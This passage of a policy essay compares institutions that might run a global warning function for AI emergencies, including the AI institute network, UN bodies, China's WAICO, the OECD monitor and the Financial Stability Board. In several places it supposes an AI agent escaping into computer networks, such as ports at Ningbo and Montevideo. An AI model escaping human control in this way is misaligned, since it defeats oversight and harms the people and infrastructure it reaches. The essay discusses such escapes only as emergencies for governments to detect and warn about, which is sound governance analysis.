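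Investigators who use one developer's model to analyse an accident could check its work with another developer's model, although both may miss the same errors. Air accident investigators rely on manufacturers' experts, but those experts work under the control of an investigator who doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to be there. An AI accident investigation board with public funding and a legal right of access could use developers' staff in the same way. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice when those staff, or the AI systems helping them, were wrong.

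## Which institution could run a global warning function

No organisation runs a global warning function for AI emergencies. A body that did would take warnings from any state, check them, pass them to every other state at risk, and raise the alarm itself if the responsible government stayed silent. It would have to be running before an emergency starts, unlike an accident board, which can begin work after the danger has passed.

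Governments could rely on direct lines alone, but they would need far more lines than if each had one to a central body. Connecting every pair of n states takes n(n − 1)/2 lines. For the 193 members of the United Nations, that would be 18,528 lines, compared with 193 for a central body.

### What the job requires

A warning body would need seven things:

1. *Staff on duty at all hours.* A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk filled takes about five people once holidays and illness are counted. A duty officer and an engineer on every shift would take about ten.
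2. *Technical skill.* Someone has to judge from a few server records whether a warning is plausible and who else is in danger.
3. *The trust of developers.* They hold the most important records, and no international body can search their systems.
4. *The United States and China as members.* Most of the leading developers are in these two countries.
5. *The right to use unofficial information.* WHO has this right for outbreaks, and an AI body would need it for reports from victims and security firms.
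6. *Money that no single member can cut off.* O'Brien and colleagues' estimate for an American reporting office suggests that the desk itself would be cheap, but testing models costs far more.
7. *Authority to raise an alert* without the consent of the state where the event began.

Mengesha draws a shorter list from nuclear safety, health and infrastructure: an advance commitment to notify, compatible procedures, and a permanent forum for coordination. A body with all three could still be useless if it needed a government's permission to issue a warning. But developers will tell a body less if it might publish what they report, so WHO's practice of keeping early reports confidential would probably suit AI too.

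### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements about each candidate in early December 2026. "Open" means that its founders would still have to decide.

| Candidate | Staff at all hours | Technical skill | Developers' trust | US and China | Unofficial information | Money | Authority to raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese centres, later opened to others | Open | Likely | Some | Both | Open | Likely | Only to each other |
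| Network of AI institutes | No | Strong | Some | No China | Informally | Uneven | No |
| UN digital technologies office | No | Little | Little | Both | No mandate | Little | No |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No | Panel only | Little | Both, but the US opposed the Panel | Published research | Little | No |
| OECD incident monitor | No | Some | Some | No China | Yes, from the news | Some | No |
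| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Not yet | Little outside China | No US | No known power | Likely | No |
| New agency like the IAEA | Open | Open | Open | Doubtful | Open | Open | Open |
| Financial Stability Board | No | Finance only | Little | Both | Within finance | Yes | Within finance, not binding |

The network of national AI institutes has the most relevant skills. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched it in November 2024. Chatham House considers it the most viable host for cross-border teams of technical experts, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. This arrangement would begin with allies that already share intelligence.

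That would be a sensible way to build a response team, but it would not work well for warning the Chinese government. The network is also a forum for research and has no shared duty desk. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CAISI, the American member, was reportedly ordered to stop publishing evaluations, which suggests that a government could also stop its own institute from sending a warning.

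The UN has the membership to run a global warning function but little of the technical skill. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened in January 2025 and mainly coordinates policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise existing research in an annual report. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, and neither it nor the Panel covers military AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), finds that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are making this worse. The digital office could still keep a list of contact points and forward messages, which takes much less expertise than assessing the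 messages.

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest candidate. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that the number of founding states has since risen to 38 and that China was the first to ratify. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, though this date may apply only to Russia's acceptance of it.

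Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Kommersant, 2026) describes WAICO's terms. Each member has one vote in a council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders took part in such a vote, 26 would have to approve an alert, and gathering those votes would be too slow in an emergency. WAICO has a secretariat but no standing body of independent scientists, and it covers only civilian AI. With the council's approval, it can accept voluntary funds from states, companies and individuals, and no rule limits one donor's share.

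The powers that Sytnik lists do not include issuing warnings. MAZU, the early-warning system that China has promised to give 30 countries, is for dangerous weather. The members also seem to have other priorities. At WAICO's first summit, Iran called for affordable access to models and computing power and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

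Membership is the larger obstacle. No G7 or EU country joined at the founding, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. In November, China's ambassador in Washington urged the United States to join, UA.News reported in *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. American membership looks unlikely while Washington is building Pax Silica, its own coalition on AI and chip supply chains. Without the United States, WAICO could pass warnings among its members but would learn of an American accident no sooner than anyone else.

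Two existing bodies could each do a small part of the job. The OECD's incident monitor already gathers unofficial reports, but too slowly for an emergency. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created in 2009, brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from about two dozen economies, including the United States and China. It could warn them if AI trading systems began to fail together, but its remit would not cover emergencies outside finance, such as an AI agent out of control in a container port.

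A pair of American and Chinese AI centres would have the right two members from the start and could open to others later. The American nuclear risk reduction centre began with one partner, the Soviet Union, and now also exchanges arms-control notices with dozens of states in Europe and Central Asia. But the AI centres do not exist yet, and each would answer to its own government, so neither could be expected to raise an alarm that its government wanted to suppress.

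### Ready-made tools or a new agency

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will create a strong new institution soon. They think rivalry makes binding coordination nearly impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They compared the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, and concluded that governments do better when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. Governments should therefore prepare tools now and activate them when a crisis comes.

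Some of the tools would be draft treaties. States would settle the scope, the main obligations and the wording in advance, and leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, until they adopted the text. The drafts would be modular, so that negotiators could use only the parts they needed in a crisis. The precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to it.

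Other tools would need no treaty. An organisation can write a crisis protocol within its existing mandate and use it when an event affects that mandate. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's digital office develop protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. States would also agree in advance on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, that would trigger a duty to report the threat.

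The case for protocols is stronger than the case for draft treaties. The Kigali draft dealt with a problem that built up over decades, and it amended a treaty that already had its own scientific advisers and fund. Negotiators have no comparable AI treaty to amend. A protocol is much easier to start with because the UN office could publish a warning template, collect contact points and promise to forward any message within an hour, and governments could begin using the service without ratifying anything.

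But a protocol cannot give an organisation powers it lacks. If the US or Chinese government knew of an escaped system and said nothing, the digital office would have no message to forward and no clear right to issue its own. Lasting cooperation may also be hard to achieve. Wilkinson and colleagues expect it to follow crises that harm all the major powers equally, but an accident caused by one country's company could fall mainly on another country's hospitals.

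Supporters of a dedicated agency can point to two occasions in 2003 when such an agency contradicted a great power. During the SARS epidemic, WHO advised people to postpone travel to Guangdong and later Beijing, and its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, said publicly that China should have sought help earlier. WHO had no treaty power to do this at the time. In March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although the United States was arguing that there was one. Both agencies had their own experts, and ElBaradei also had inspectors in Iraq, whereas a digital office with a message template would have had no independent basis for disputing a government's account.

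Events in the same year also show how limited this independence is. Canada protested when WHO advised against travel to Toronto, and WHO withdrew the advice within a week, though it gave falling transmission as the reason. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that by 2020 WHO was already too weak to coordinate the response to COVID-19. A great power can also leave the organization, as the United States has done.

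A new agency would also take years to build. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it was founded in July 1957. But governments could agree on the two nuclear treaties so soon after Chernobyl partly because the IAEA already existed and could draft and run them. Mengesha argues that AI governance has to build this kind of capacity before a disaster, because severe harm and short response times leave little room to learn from one. Chatham House itself says that a formal organisation for crisis coordination may be feasible in the future.

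Governments could start with protocols and add one power that usually belongs to a dedicated agency, the right to ask a government a question and announce that it has not answered. This is a much weaker power than a right to inspect. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept outside access to model weights, but a body that only asks whether a system has escaped doesn't need the weights. Washington and Beijing might still refuse to grant this power, since the announcement of an unanswered question would embarrass them. If they did, other states could give it to a body of their own, which would have less information but could at least publish what victims reported.

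### States outside the leading two

At WAICO's launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In an emergency, smaller states have more modest needs, namely a contact point that receives the warning and technicians who can act on it.

A channel between Washington and Beijing may not get a warning to other countries. Suppose an AI agent escapes into computers at the port of Ningbo and also reaches Montevideo. Washington has a strong reason to tell Beijing, which might otherwise retaliate, and it would probably tell its allies. Uruguay cannot threaten either power, so neither would be in a hurry to warn it. Beijing might see a Uruguayan address in the network records from Ningbo, but if Washington had sent its warning in confidence,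 Chinese officials would need permission to pass it on.

The two governments could fix this by agreeing that either may forward the signs of an attack and the protective steps to any state at risk, unless the government that sent the information objects within an hour. Details about the model would stay between the two. The UN's directory of cyber contacts could supply many of the contacts needed. Some governments would also need help using the message. For example, a port can't use a list of network addresses if it has no one who can search its records.

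Third states have a lot to contribute. They can see what happens on their own networks, as Australia did once it knew where to look, and they can order local companies to disconnect a rented server. Britain's institute can test advanced models, and a neutral country could investigate an accident that neither power trusted the other to explain. A small state could also run the relay. Austria forwards notices of missile launches among the more than 140 states that have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002. The United States and Russia have joined but China has not, so a neutral host does not guarantee that every country will use the service.

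Rivalry over membership could make a global warning function harder to run. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in the American coalition, though it has not adopted such a rule. The EU has joined Pax Silica, and China has since invited the European Commission into WAICO, according to Zerkalo.az, which relays a report from Brussels. If each coalition shared warnings only with its own members, a state that belonged to neither might receive none. A state forced to choose would lose contact with half of the world's leading developers. The United States and China could avoid this, and give up little, by keeping emergency contact points separate from membership in either coalition.
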